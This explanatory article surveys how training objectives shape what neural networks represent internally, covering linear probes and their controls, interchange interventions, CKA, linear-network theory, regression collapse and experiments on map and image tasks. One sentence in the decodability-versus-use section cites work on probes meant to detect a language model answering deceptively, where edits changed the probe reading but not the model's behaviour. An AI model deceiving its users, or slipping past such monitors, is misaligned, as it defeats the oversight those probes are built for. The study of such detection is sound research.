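# How training objectives determine which quantities neural networks represent internally

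## What does it mean for a network to represent a quantity, and to use it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a list of measurements, into an output through several layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. Before training, the weights are random. Training runs through a large set of examples, compares the network's output on each with a target (the quantity the network should output) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The error measure and the target together make up the objective.

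The training objective scores only the network's output, so it doesn't specify what the intermediate activations should represent. Two networks trained on the same inputs but different targets can end up representing different quantities. To identify them, a researcher has to determine from hundreds of unlabelled numbers per layer whether the network represents, say, energy. Researchers mostly use two tests, which often give conflicting results. One checks whether the quantity can be read from the activations, and the other changes the activations and measures the effect on the output.

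### A pendulum, its state and its energy

A frictionless pendulum is a convenient test case. Its full state consists of its angle from the vertical, θ, and its angular velocity, ω, because these two numbers determine all its later motion. With unit mass and unit length, they obey θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −g sin θ, where the dot means rate of change and g is the strength of gravity. In next-state prediction, the network receives θ and ω and is trained to predict their values one short time step later. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, simulated this system in steps of 0.02 time units and trained small networks on it.

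The pendulum's energy, E = ½ω² − g cos θ, is conserved, meaning that it stays the same throughout a swing. With g = 9.8, a pendulum at rest at 60° has E = 0 − 9.8 × 0.5 = −4.9, and one passing its lowest point at ω = 3.13 has E = 4.9 − 9.8 = −4.9. Both states occur in the same swing, but a fiftieth of a second later the first pendulum is at 59.9° with ω = −0.17 and the second is at 3.6° with ω = 3.12. Energy alone therefore does not determine the next state, even though θ and ω together determine the energy.

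### Reading a quantity off the activations

Suppose someone has trained a network to predict next states and wants to know whether energy is in there somewhere. The usual tool is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many states, and records for each one the activations h of a chosen layer along with the true energy. A linear regression then looks for weights w and a constant b that bring w·h + b close to E. The score is R², which the researcher computes on states that played no part in the fit:

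R² = 1 − Σ(Eᵢ − Êᵢ)² / Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)²

Here Êᵢ is the probe's estimate for state i and Ē is the mean energy. An R² of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean every time. Energy is decodable at that layer, by that kind of probe, when R² is close to 1. The probe is linear because the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so it can pick up in a single step whatever a linear probe can read.

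A high R² may not show that the network has learned about energy. One reason is that the quantity may already be easy to read from the input. The web post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to a camera, which nobody credits with having learned to recognise objects just because a classifier can label its pictures. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar case in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. A probe that told two tasks apart scored 1.000 at all 32 layers because the tasks use different words. The score therefore couldn't show where in the network the distinction mattered, which turned out to be around layer 5.

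A probe can also recover a quantity from a layer that has had no training. Random weights produce many nonlinear functions of θ and ω, and with enough units, some weighted sum of them will closely approximate ½ω² − g cos θ. The untrained control corrects for this by fitting the same probe to the same architecture with its initial random weights and counting only the trained network's improvement over that baseline.

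Linear probes can decode a quantity almost as well from a random network as from a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) made this comparison for SynFlowNet, a network that assembles candidate drug molecules from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. Probes decoded eleven chemical properties from its activations, and they did essentially as well on every property with a random network of identical architecture. For drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other. A S and colleagues concluded that the properties were decodable because of the architecture and the way it encodes atoms. They also ran the probes directly on a list of chemical descriptors, without a network, which measures how well the properties can be decoded from the input alone.

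A probe is also trained, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading out what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No language model can have learned such tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The hidden layer raised part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points and made that accuracy much weaker evidence of what ELMo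 represents.

Neither control is enough on its own. In the same web post, a flexible probe scored 97.1% on a random baseline and 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer. By that comparison, training had added nothing. But selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe there relied less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo had learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is not a fair comparison with real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but its random tag never changes, which makes memorising the best strategy on the control task.

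The control task is also less informative for physical quantities. Words recur, so a probe that memorises a word's tag can predict it in new sentences. Pendulum states hardly ever recur exactly, so a probe fitted to shuffled energies will score about zero on new states almost whatever the layer contains. Shuffling catches mistakes in the procedure, such as test data leaking into the fit, but it provides little evidence about whether training led the layer to encode energy. Most of that evidence has to come from the untrained control.

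### Changing the activations and watching the output

A probe that survives every control still measures a correlation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, made the point with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. To test for an effect they used the interchange intervention, which goes as follows:

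1. Run the network on one input, the base, and note its output.
2. Run it on a second input, the source or donor, and record the activations at the place of interest.
3. Run the base again, and at that place put in the donor's activations.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and compare the new output with the old one.

Their worked example is a network that adds three numbers, hypothesized to store the sum of the first two at some location before adding the third. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, they rerun it on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other result counts against it, even if a probe can accurately decode the partial sum from the activations there.

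Quantities seldom sit neatly in one unit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a distributed version of the intervention for quantities spread over many units, and the simplest case swaps a single direction in the activations. Liao and Cao do this with the direction that the probe found:

h_new = h(s) + û (û·h(s′) − û·h(s))

Here s is the base state, s′ is the donor state, and û is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The edit replaces the base state's component along the energy direction with the donor's and leaves all perpendicular components unchanged.

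Imagine a network whose target is the turning point, the largest angle of the swing. A pendulum that passes its lowest point at ω = 1 will turn at about 18°. A pendulum at rest at 60° is already at its turning point. Use the first as base and the second as donor, and swap along the energy direction. If the later layers rely on that direction, the output should move from 18° towards 60°. If it stays at 18°, the energy reading was there and made no difference. A swap along a random direction of the same length shows how much any disturbance would have moved the output. (Liao and Cao condense many such swaps into one number, the correlation between the change in output and the change in the quantity.)

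Together the two tests separate three findings that the word "represent" tends to blur:

- The probe fails, so energy is not decodable from this layer by this kind of probe.
- The probe succeeds and the swap leaves the output alone, so energy is decodable but apparently unused.
- The probe succeeds and the output follows the donor's energy, so energy is decodable and used.

The middle case also occurs in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a model is answering a factual question truthfully or deceptively. Editing features that only the probe depended on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

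A network may use a quantity even when a swap leaves its output unchanged. A layer may hold several copies of the quantity, and if the swap overwrites only one, the others can still affect the output. Liao and Cao therefore treat their single-direction measurements of use as lower bounds. An unchanged output is decent evidence that the network doesn't use the quantity, and the evidence is better when swapping several directions at once also leaves the output unchanged.

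### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that each test sometimes succeeded where the other failed, even within a single network. They studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and carries a separate vector of activations, called a token, for each patch through its layers. At every layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens. The network computes its answer from the final state of an additional token, CLS, which doesn't correspond to any patch.

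Huang and Chang's network had 12 layers and 768 activations per token. It was pretrained on photographs, and they trained it further to count objects in synthetic images of black squares one patch in size and rectangles three patches long. They used 100 images for each count from 1 to 10 and kept a quarter of the images for testing. The network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

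For the interventions, they made pairs of images. For example, one image contained objects A and B, the other only A, and the network correctly answered 2 and 1. They then moved tokens from one run into the other, layer by layer. In the early layers, the answers changed as expected. Putting B's token into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and replacing B's token with one from an empty patch changed it from 2 to 1.

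In the middle layers, Huang and Chang swapped only the token of object A, which is present in both images, so the swap neither adds nor removes an object. The answer still changed, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, to match the image the token came from. Yet linear probes on object tokens in these layers recovered the total count only weakly. By the final layers, the accuracy of probes on object tokens exceeded 90%, but swapping those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token recovered the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

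Images with more objects show that the object tokens in the middle layers pushed the answer towards the larger count without carrying the exact number. Moving the rectangle's token from a four-object image into an image of just the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) and had no effect from layer 9 on. Moving one square's token as well raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7. No combination of the rectangle's token with two squares' tokens produced 4.

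The study is small, with one trained network and 20 image pairs, and its two findings are not equally well supported. The weak probe scores in the middle layers may be partly due to limited data, since about 750 training images are few for a probe on 768 activations. The swaps also replaced whole tokens, so something other than the count could have changed the answers. The opposite mismatch, where the count can be decoded but has no effect on the answer, is harder to explain away, because too little data cannot produce 90% accuracy on new images. At the very end of the network, the architecture guarantees this mismatch, because nothing in an object token can reach the answer after the last attention step. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that attention reads from the object tokens in the middle layers and has finished writing to CLS by the end.

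### Why "not decodable" is weaker than "absent"

The pendulum is a cleaner example of a probe failing on a layer that contains everything needed to compute the quantity. Liao and Cao forced a next-state network through a layer of only two units. They report that this layer stores the state, and that a linear probe for energy scored an R² of about 0.003 on it. The probe explained almost none of the variation in energy, even though E can be computed exactly from θ and ω, which make up the state.

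If the two units encode θ and ω in roughly linear form, the symmetry of E explains the near-zero score. E has the same value at (θ, ω) and at (−θ, −ω), so over a set of swings that covers both sides equally, every weighted sum of θ and ω is uncorrelated with E, and the best linear probe predicts the mean of E for every input.

A more flexible probe would succeed, but only by doing the squaring and the cosine itself. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions leaked into a language model's training data, points out that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen place, while a sufficiently expressive probe recovers anything that can be computed from the input. A flexible enough probe can therefore recover energy, or any other function of the state, from any layer that retains the full state, so it is never literally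 true that energy is absent from such a layer. The linear probe tests whether the network has already computed E from θ and ω, in a form that the next layer can read with one weighted sum. The choice of objective can plausibly change the answer to this narrower question.

Probes and interchange interventions both need someone to name the quantity first. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does not. It compares two networks over the same inputs. Put their activations into matrices X and Y, with one row per input, and subtract each column's mean. In its common linear form the score is

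CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations match up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 means that no linear relation connects them. CKA is useful for asking whether two objectives led to similar activations. It does not identify what the networks share. Directions with large variance also dominate the score, so two networks can come out near 1 although one of them carries energy in a faint direction that the other lacks.

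### Harding's criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science tend to require more than decodability before they call something a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns three criteria from that literature into tests. The first, Information, requires that the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe establishes. The second, Use, requires that the system use this information for its task, so editing the activations to remove it should make the output worse. The third, Misrepresentation, requires that the activations can be wrong about the property, so editing them to correct an error should make the output better.

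Harding illustrates the last criterion with BERT, a language model, and the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT classifies the sentence as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. Then changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should raise the probability of the answer "grammatical". If it does not, the explanation fails. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and accepts that components may represent properties to varying degrees.

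Both of Harding's edits should leave the information about all other properties unchanged, which is difficult when physical quantities depend on one another. A pendulum's energy is a function of θ and ω, so no edit can change the energy, keep both θ and ω, and still describe a possible pendulum. A swap along the energy direction can therefore leave the layer with the base's angle and velocity but the donor's energy, a combination that no real input produces. The network's output then depends on which of these conflicting values it learned to use in training.

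## Why would the objective decide what a network keeps?

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. If the output does not depend on some hidden quantity, changing that quantity cannot reduce the error, so training neither builds it nor removes it. The simplest network that shows this has two layers and no nonlinear function. It computes ŷ = W₂W₁x: the matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and W₂ turns those into the output. Such a network can express only linear functions, but its hidden layer still develops during training, and the mathematics is exact. (Theorists also use it to compare networks that predict a learned encoding of the data with networks that reconstruct the raw data.)

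### The training signal for a hidden quantity

Let y be the target and let the error be ½‖y − W₂W₁x‖², averaged over the training data. For one example, the gradient of this error with respect to W₁ is −W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ. Averaging over examples and moving against the gradient in very small steps gives the rule that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, take as their starting point:

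dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx)

Here t is training time, Σxx is the average of xxᵀ, and Σyx is the average of yxᵀ. The bracket measures how the remaining error covaries with each input. Multiplying by W₂ᵀ passes this back to the hidden layer, weighted by how strongly each hidden unit affects the output.

Now take a direction u in the hidden layer that the output does not read, so that W₂u = 0. The hidden layer's component along u is uᵀW₁x, and its weights change at the rate

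uᵀ dW₁/dt = (W₂u)ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx) = 0

Whatever the layer carries along u therefore stays exactly as it was.

The output weights are also trained, so the output may begin to depend on the component along u. The weight on that component changes at a rate equal to the average of (y − ŷ)(u·h), which is nonzero only if the component covaries with the remaining error. A hidden quantity therefore gains an output weight, and through it a training signal of its own, if it could reduce the error but not if it is uncorrelated with the error.

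### An example with two inputs

A linear probe can recover a quantity from a hidden layer even if the network doesn't use it to compute the output. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is x₁. Let the hidden layer be (x₁, 0.1x₂) and let the output weights be W₂ = (1, 0). The output is x₁, so the error is zero and training has stopped. A linear probe for x₂ multiplies the second activation by 10 and scores R² = 1. But that activation has an output weight of 0, so replacing it with its value for any other input doesn't change the output.

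The perfect score is sensitive to noise. If both activations carry independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the second has a variance of 0.01 from x₂ and 0.01 from noise, so the best linear probe explains 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5 of the variance in x₂. The same noise barely affects x₁, whose R² falls only to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A probe that penalises large weights also tends to miss faint components like x₂. Liao and Cao use such a probe but first scale every activation to the same variance, which makes a faint unit as easy to read as a strong one.

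Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With strength λ, the weight that carries x₂ follows 0.1e^(−λt), because shrinking it doesn't increase the error. Shrinking the two weights on the path of x₁ does increase the error, so training counteracts the decay and they settle where their product is 1 − λ. When the x₂ weight has halved to 0.05, a probe on the noisy activations has an R² of 0.2, and at 0.01 its R² is about 0.01. Without noise, R² would stay at 1 even as the weight shrank, because the probe could multiply by 20 or 100 instead of 10.

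When the target is instead (x₁, x₂), with the same hidden layer and an output that at first ignores x₂, the error covaries with the second activation. That activation's output weight b therefore starts to grow, and then its hidden weight a does too. Training ends when ab = 1. Gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, here at 0.01, so a ends at 1.0025 and b at 0.9975. The hidden layer then carries x₂ about as strongly as x₁, and the noisy probe scores 0.99 for both. Swapping in the second activation from another input changes the second output by the full difference between the two inputs' x₂ values.

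Every solution with the second target must keep x₂, because each output is a weighted sum of the hidden activations and one output has to equal x₂. More generally, if a network of any size has a linear last step and predicts its target accurately, a linear probe can decode the target from the last hidden layer. The objective doesn't guarantee anything about what else that layer contains.

### How much freedom zero error leaves

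In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every pair of weight matrices W₁, W₂ that minimises the error in a two-layer linear network. In each solution, W₁ carries the input directions relevant to the target. It can also carry almost any mixture of irrelevant directions, as long as the output weights W₂ can cancel any interference.

Cancellation complicates the test for whether a network uses a quantity. Suppose the target is x₁, the hidden layer is (x₁ + x₂, x₂), and W₂ = (1, −1), so the output is exactly x₁. Replacing only the second activation with its value from another input, x₂′, changes the output by x₂ − x₂′. The later layer does use x₂, but only to cancel the x₂ in the first activation, so the output of the network as a whole does not depend on x₂.

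If the task permits so much, something else must explain why trained networks often look tidier. Braun and colleagues compared several candidates:

- Keeping the weights small removes the excess. Of all solutions with minimal error, those with the smallest total squared weights carry only the relevant directions.
- Noise on the inputs does not. The expected error then depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same whether or not the hidden layer carries x₂.
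- Noise on the weights does, because a random disturbance of the output weight on 0.1x₂ lets some x₂ leak into the output.
- Good performance on new data does not, since networks with very different hidden layers can compute the same function everywhere.

They then tested nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units on images of handwritten digits. The units were ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. They altered a trained network so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. In a second demonstration, they added hidden units with arbitrary input weights and zero output weights, a larger version of the two-input example. This left test error unchanged, but when they added noise to the weights, the error rose faster than in the original networks.

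In Braun and colleagues' linear simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on whether the first network carried irrelevant inputs, and much less on whether the two computed the same function. A researcher therefore needs to know that both networks had the same weight decay, noise and initial weights before attributing a difference in their activations to the objective.

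### What the initial weights leave behind

In the two-input example somebody placed 0.1x₂ in the hidden layer by hand. In practice it would come from the random initial weights, and its size would depend on theirs. Saxe and colleagues solved this case for inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They split the task into independent modes, each linking one direction of the input to one direction of the output with a strength s, which measures how strongly the two covary. If a is the weight from the input direction into the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output, then, from suitable starting weights,

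da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

When the weights start small and equal, their product ab stays near zero for a while and then rises steeply to s. This takes roughly (1/s) ln(s/ε) units of time, where ε is the product's starting value. With ε = 0.001, a mode of strength 1 needs about 7 units and a mode of strength 0.1 needs about 46. A direction that does not covary with the target has s = 0 and never grows. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves when they simulated a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that the similarity probably depends on the task.

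The same equations show that an irrelevant direction already present in the activations can remain there after training removes it from the output. With s = 0, both weights shrink until their product is zero, while a² − b² stays constant. If x₂ starts with a = 1 and b = 0.5, training drives b to 0, but a only falls to √0.75, about 0.87. With noise of 0.1 on the activations, a probe still recovers x₂ with R² = 0.99. If both weights start 100 times smaller, a never exceeds 0.01 and the probe's R² is at most 0.01. Both networks learn the target equally well, so the difference in R² comes entirely from the size of the initial weights.

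Researchers call these two kinds of training lazy and rich. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita et al., 2024) describes lazy training as training that barely changes the hidden representations. The network fits its target by combining the random features it started with. In rich training, also called feature learning, the hidden layer changes to suit the task. Large initial weights tend to produce lazy training, and small ones tend to produce rich training. The untrained control should score about as well as a lazily trained network for almost any quantity, because the trained network's hidden layer is still close to its random starting point.

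Dominé and colleagues solved the training of two-layer linear networks for a range of ratios between the two layers' weights and found that the ratio, like the weights' overall size, moves a network between the lazy and rich regimes. Their solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of input and output. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), unequal layers tend to make linear networks lazy but can make nonlinear networks either lazy or rich. A researcher therefore can't tell which regime a practical network is in from the scale of its initial weights alone, but can by comparing its activations before and after training. Depth also matters, because in the theory reviewed by *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), additional linear layers favour mappings of low rank, which use few independent directions.

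### Collapse in regression networks

Regression networks, which output continuous numbers, keep little more than the target requires in their last hidden layer when they train for long enough with weight decay. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, studied six datasets with targets of one to three numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints, a car's speed and steering angle, or a person's age. The last hidden layer of the robot networks had 256 units, but by the end of training its activations lay almost entirely in a subspace with only as many dimensions as the target had numbers. The output weights spanned the same subspace. Andriopoulos and colleagues call this neural regression collapse.

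To explain this collapse, they treated the last layer's activations as numbers that training can set freely, independent of the input, and penalised large activations and large output weights. Every optimal solution then makes the activations a linear function of the target. For a single target number y, each activation vector is a fixed direction multiplied by the difference between y and its mean. When they removed the penalties, the optimal solutions also included activations with an arbitrary additional component that does not affect the output, as in the two-layer network. Experiments were consistent with this, since there was no collapse without weight decay and a small amount was enough to produce it. The theory also predicts that a strong enough penalty removes part of the target itself, starting with the components that vary least.

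Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern below the last layer, both in plain eight-layer networks and in ResNets (image networks in which each block adds its output to its input). The collapsed layers were mostly those near the output. The number of dimensions that remained depended on how much information the target carried rather than how many numbers it contained. When the target was four nearly identical measurements of the same computation's runtime, the activations collapsed to about one dimension. Weight decay again affected whether a network collapsed. A ResNet that predicted speed and steering collapsed at a weight decay of 0.005 but not at 0.0005 or below, although the networks that did not collapse also had low training and test error.

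Rangamani and Unal define a collapsed layer as one that contains information only about the target, but their measurements cannot establish that. Their main measure is the share of the activations' variance outside the leading dimensions. In the hidden layer (x₁, 0.1x₂), that share is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, so the layer would count as nearly collapsed for the target x₁. Without noise, a probe can still recover x₂ perfectly. Collapse shows that other quantities contribute little to the variance, and whether a probe can still decode them depends on noise, numerical precision and the amount of probe data.

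Collapse also seems to be a sign of too much compression, at least in robot control. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared networks on five locomotion tasks and found that collapsed networks had higher test error. They estimated how many dimensions the activations fill by comparing the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In a collapsed network for Hopper, a one-legged robot with three torques to predict, the activations had shrunk to a single curve, although the targets fill about 2.9 dimensions. Rangamani and Unal suggest that collapse helps a network generalise, citing the small gap between training and test error in collapsed networks. Comparing the test errors of collapsed and uncollapsed networks, as the 2025 paper does, tests this more directly. That paper also reports that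 dropout (switching off random units during training) and additional depth can cause collapse with little or no weight decay.

### What a linear probe can find in a collapsed state predictor

Collapse yields a prediction about energy. Suppose the last hidden layer of a next-state network has collapsed to a flat subspace with as many dimensions as the state, and the output weights send different points of this subspace to different outputs. The mapping can then be reversed, so the activations are h = Aŷ + c for some fixed matrix A and vector c. A linear probe on this layer computes

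w·h + k = (Aᵀw)·ŷ + (w·c + k)

where w and k are the probe's weights and constant. This is a weighted sum of the predicted state variables plus a constant. No linear probe can therefore do better on this layer than a linear regression on the predicted state itself.

A mass on a spring, with position q and velocity v in suitable units, has energy E = ½(q² + v²). Energy is conserved, so the same formula gives the current energy when applied to the next state, which an accurate network outputs. But if the data contain (q, v) and (−q, −v) equally often, the best linear probe for energy on that output scores R² = 0, by the same symmetry argument as for the pendulum's two-unit layer.

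The score of zero depends on centred data. Take one predicted variable y that is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, and probe for y². Writing y = m + σz gives y² = m² + 2mσz + σ²z², in which only the middle term is linear in z. The linear part has variance 4m²σ² and the quadratic part 2σ⁴, so

R² = 2m² / (2m² + σ²)

This R² is 0 for m = 0, 0.67 for m = σ and 0.89 for m = 2σ. So a wheel that always spins in the same direction could give a high R² for the square of its speed even if the network computed only the speed. Running the same regression on the true next state would reveal this.

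Layers that have not collapsed can give quite different results. Liao and Cao's next-state network for a wave scored only 0.13 for energy, but their ordinary pendulum network scored 1.00. Nonlinear units can give a state predictor a high score without any pressure to represent energy. Suppose a layer has to pass on a velocity ω, normally distributed with mean 0, using two ReLU units without constant terms. One unit outputs ω when ω is positive, and the other outputs −ω when ω is negative. The output uses only their difference, ω, but a linear probe can use their sum, |ω|, to recover ω² with R² = 0.88. Weight decay can't remove |ω| without also removing ω, because both depend on the same two units. A network with constant terms could avoid this by shifting a unit into the range where it is always positive and therefore linear.

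### Which assumptions fail in large networks

The step at the output carries over most directly. In any network with a linear last layer and squared error, the training signal that reaches the last hidden activations is W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ), which has no component in directions that don't affect the output. But in a deep nonlinear network, the same earlier weights produce both the components that affect the output and those that don't. Training that improves the first also changes the second, as with ω and |ω|, so a quantity that doesn't affect the output may grow, shrink or change form.

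Real inputs are also correlated, whereas Saxe and colleagues' solution assumes they are not. If x₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with the target x₁, training from small weights first builds the hidden feature x₁ + 0.5x₂ and only later removes the second term. If training stops early, part of that term remains. Even when the hidden layer contains only x₁, a linear probe can predict x₂ with R² = 0.25. In physical data, where many quantities vary together, a modest probe score for a quantity may reflect only its correlation with something else the network represents.

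The theory of collapse describes the end of training. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained their robot networks for between 200,000 and 1.5 million passes through the data, and Rangamani and Unal saw collapse begin only after training and test error levelled off. Large language models, by contrast, typically see most of their training data once or a few times. The theory also treats the last layer's activations as free variables, although a real network has to compute them from its input. Rangamani and Unal leave the theory for deeper layers open and note that, for classification into more than two classes, collapse below the last layer is not always optimal even when the activations are free. In networks whose blocks add their output to their input, a quantity that nothing reads also passes from layer to layer unless some block cancels it.

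The size of the target matters most when comparing objectives. Andriopoulos and colleagues assume that the target has no more dimensions than the last hidden layer, and in their experiments it has far fewer, so collapse removes nearly everything else. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a few thousand activations, and a model of a fluid may output the velocity at every point of a grid. With targets this large, collapse to the target's dimension need not remove anything.

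## What differs inside networks trained on different tasks about the same world?

Few of the exact results for linear networks hold for nonlinear ones, so researchers study nonlinear networks by experiment. They keep the subject matter the same, change what the network has to output, and compare the activations. Park (2026) did this with a map of the world in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*.

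### Seven tasks on one map

The map places 5,075 real cities at coordinates equal to ten times their longitude and latitude. The networks receive no coordinates, only strings such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, which gives the distance between two cities identified by randomly assigned numbers. Each network is a small transformer with six layers and 128 activations per character, and it learns to predict each next character in these strings. A million distance questions cover at most 8% of the 12.9 million pairs of cities, so a network can answer most new questions only if it has inferred the cities' locations from other answers.

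Park defined seven tasks on this map and trained a separate network on each. The table gives the shape that the cities' activations formed along their directions of largest variance. The last column, which follows from geometry, lists changes to the map that would leave every answer in that task the same, apart from rounding.

| Task | Output | Shape of the activations | Undetectable changes to the map |
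|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Threads | Shift, rotation, reflection |
| Perimeter | Perimeter of a polygon of cities | Often a two-dimensional sheet | Shift, rotation, reflection |
| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | Two-dimensional sheet | The same, plus uniform rescaling |
| Triangle area | Area between three cities | Arcs | Shift, and any rotation, reflection, stretch or shear that preserves area |
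| Compass | One of eight directions | Fragmented clusters | Shift, uniform rescaling |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of others | Diffuse cloud | Shift, rotation, reflection, any stretch or shear |
| Crossing | Whether two segments between cities cross | Not learned alone | Shift, rotation, reflection, any stretch or shear |

For every task except crossing, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of about 1.0. The network trained only on crossing never achieved accuracy far above chance, and its coordinate R² never rose. In the other networks, the cities' arrangement settled within roughly the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept improving.

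The activations were much less alike than the probe scores. Park compared the networks at layer 5 using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over three random starts. With the crossing task excluded, scores for pairs of tasks went as low as 0.48, and the distance networks resembled the others least. Some of this variation does not come from the objective, because networks trained on the same task from different random starts could also differ considerably.

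The last column of the table helps explain how near-perfect probe scores can coexist with low similarity. Triangle areas are the same on the true map and on a copy stretched to twice its width and squeezed to half its height, so a network trained on areas could have built either. A linear probe scores 1.0 on both because it can undo any shift, rotation, stretch or shear. CKA is unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but uneven stretching changes it. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA between the stretched copy and the original is only 0.75.

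However, stretches can't fully explain the differences. Distances and angles each determine the map up to changes that CKA ignores, so networks trained on them should look alike under CKA if their activations encoded only the map. Their activations must therefore also differ in directions that a coordinate probe doesn't use. Consistent with this, Park's plots show large differences between tasks once the view rotates away from the probe's directions.

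Park's networks differ in their inputs as well as their targets. A distance question contains two cities, a triangle question contains three, and each task has its own prefix. A stricter comparison would give every network the same inputs and change only the required answer.

### The same images with different labels

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained standard image networks to classify either the shape, the colour or the texture in a picture. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and angle. They then tested which of the three features they could decode from the activations with linear classifiers. In the main comparison, the features were uncorrelated and each had seven possible values, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

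Colour, shape and texture could all be decoded well above chance before training. In AlexNet, an early deep image network, a linear classifier decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer while the network's weights were still random. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was the hardest. Training a network to classify one of these features made that feature easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other two features became harder to decode than before training, though they stayed above chance. In AlexNet, this decline was largest in the layers near the output.

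With matched inputs, the label changes what a linear classifier can read, partly by suppressing the irrelevant features. Weight decay and interference from learning the labelled feature may both contribute to this suppression. The layers near AlexNet's output were also narrow, with 29 units each, and Hermann and Lampinen left the effect of width to future work.

They then trained networks on datasets in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one dataset, each shape always had its own colour. After training, colour remained almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet's activations, but shape was less decodable than before training in two of the three layers they examined. When shape and texture were paired instead, shape was more decodable after training. In both cases, the more decodable feature had also been easier to decode from the untrained network. A likely reason is that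 the feature already present in the random activations reduces the error sooner, and once the error is small, little training signal remains for learning the other.

Hermann and Lampinen varied how often a second feature matched the labelled one, from the chance rate of 10% up to 90%. This correlation made surprisingly little difference. Networks generally preserved or suppressed the second feature to about the same degree across this range, and slightly enhanced it only at 90%. The linear theory predicts that a correlated input becomes part of the hidden feature early in training, which would have suggested a steadier rise.

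Networks could favor an easy feature over a hard one that predicted the label better. In this test, the inputs were lists of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1 and can't be computed by a single weighted sum. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. The hard feature could be reliably decoded from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better, so the layer may no longer have retained enough of the input. Single digits could still be decoded with around 80% accuracy, but complicated combinations were hard to recover.

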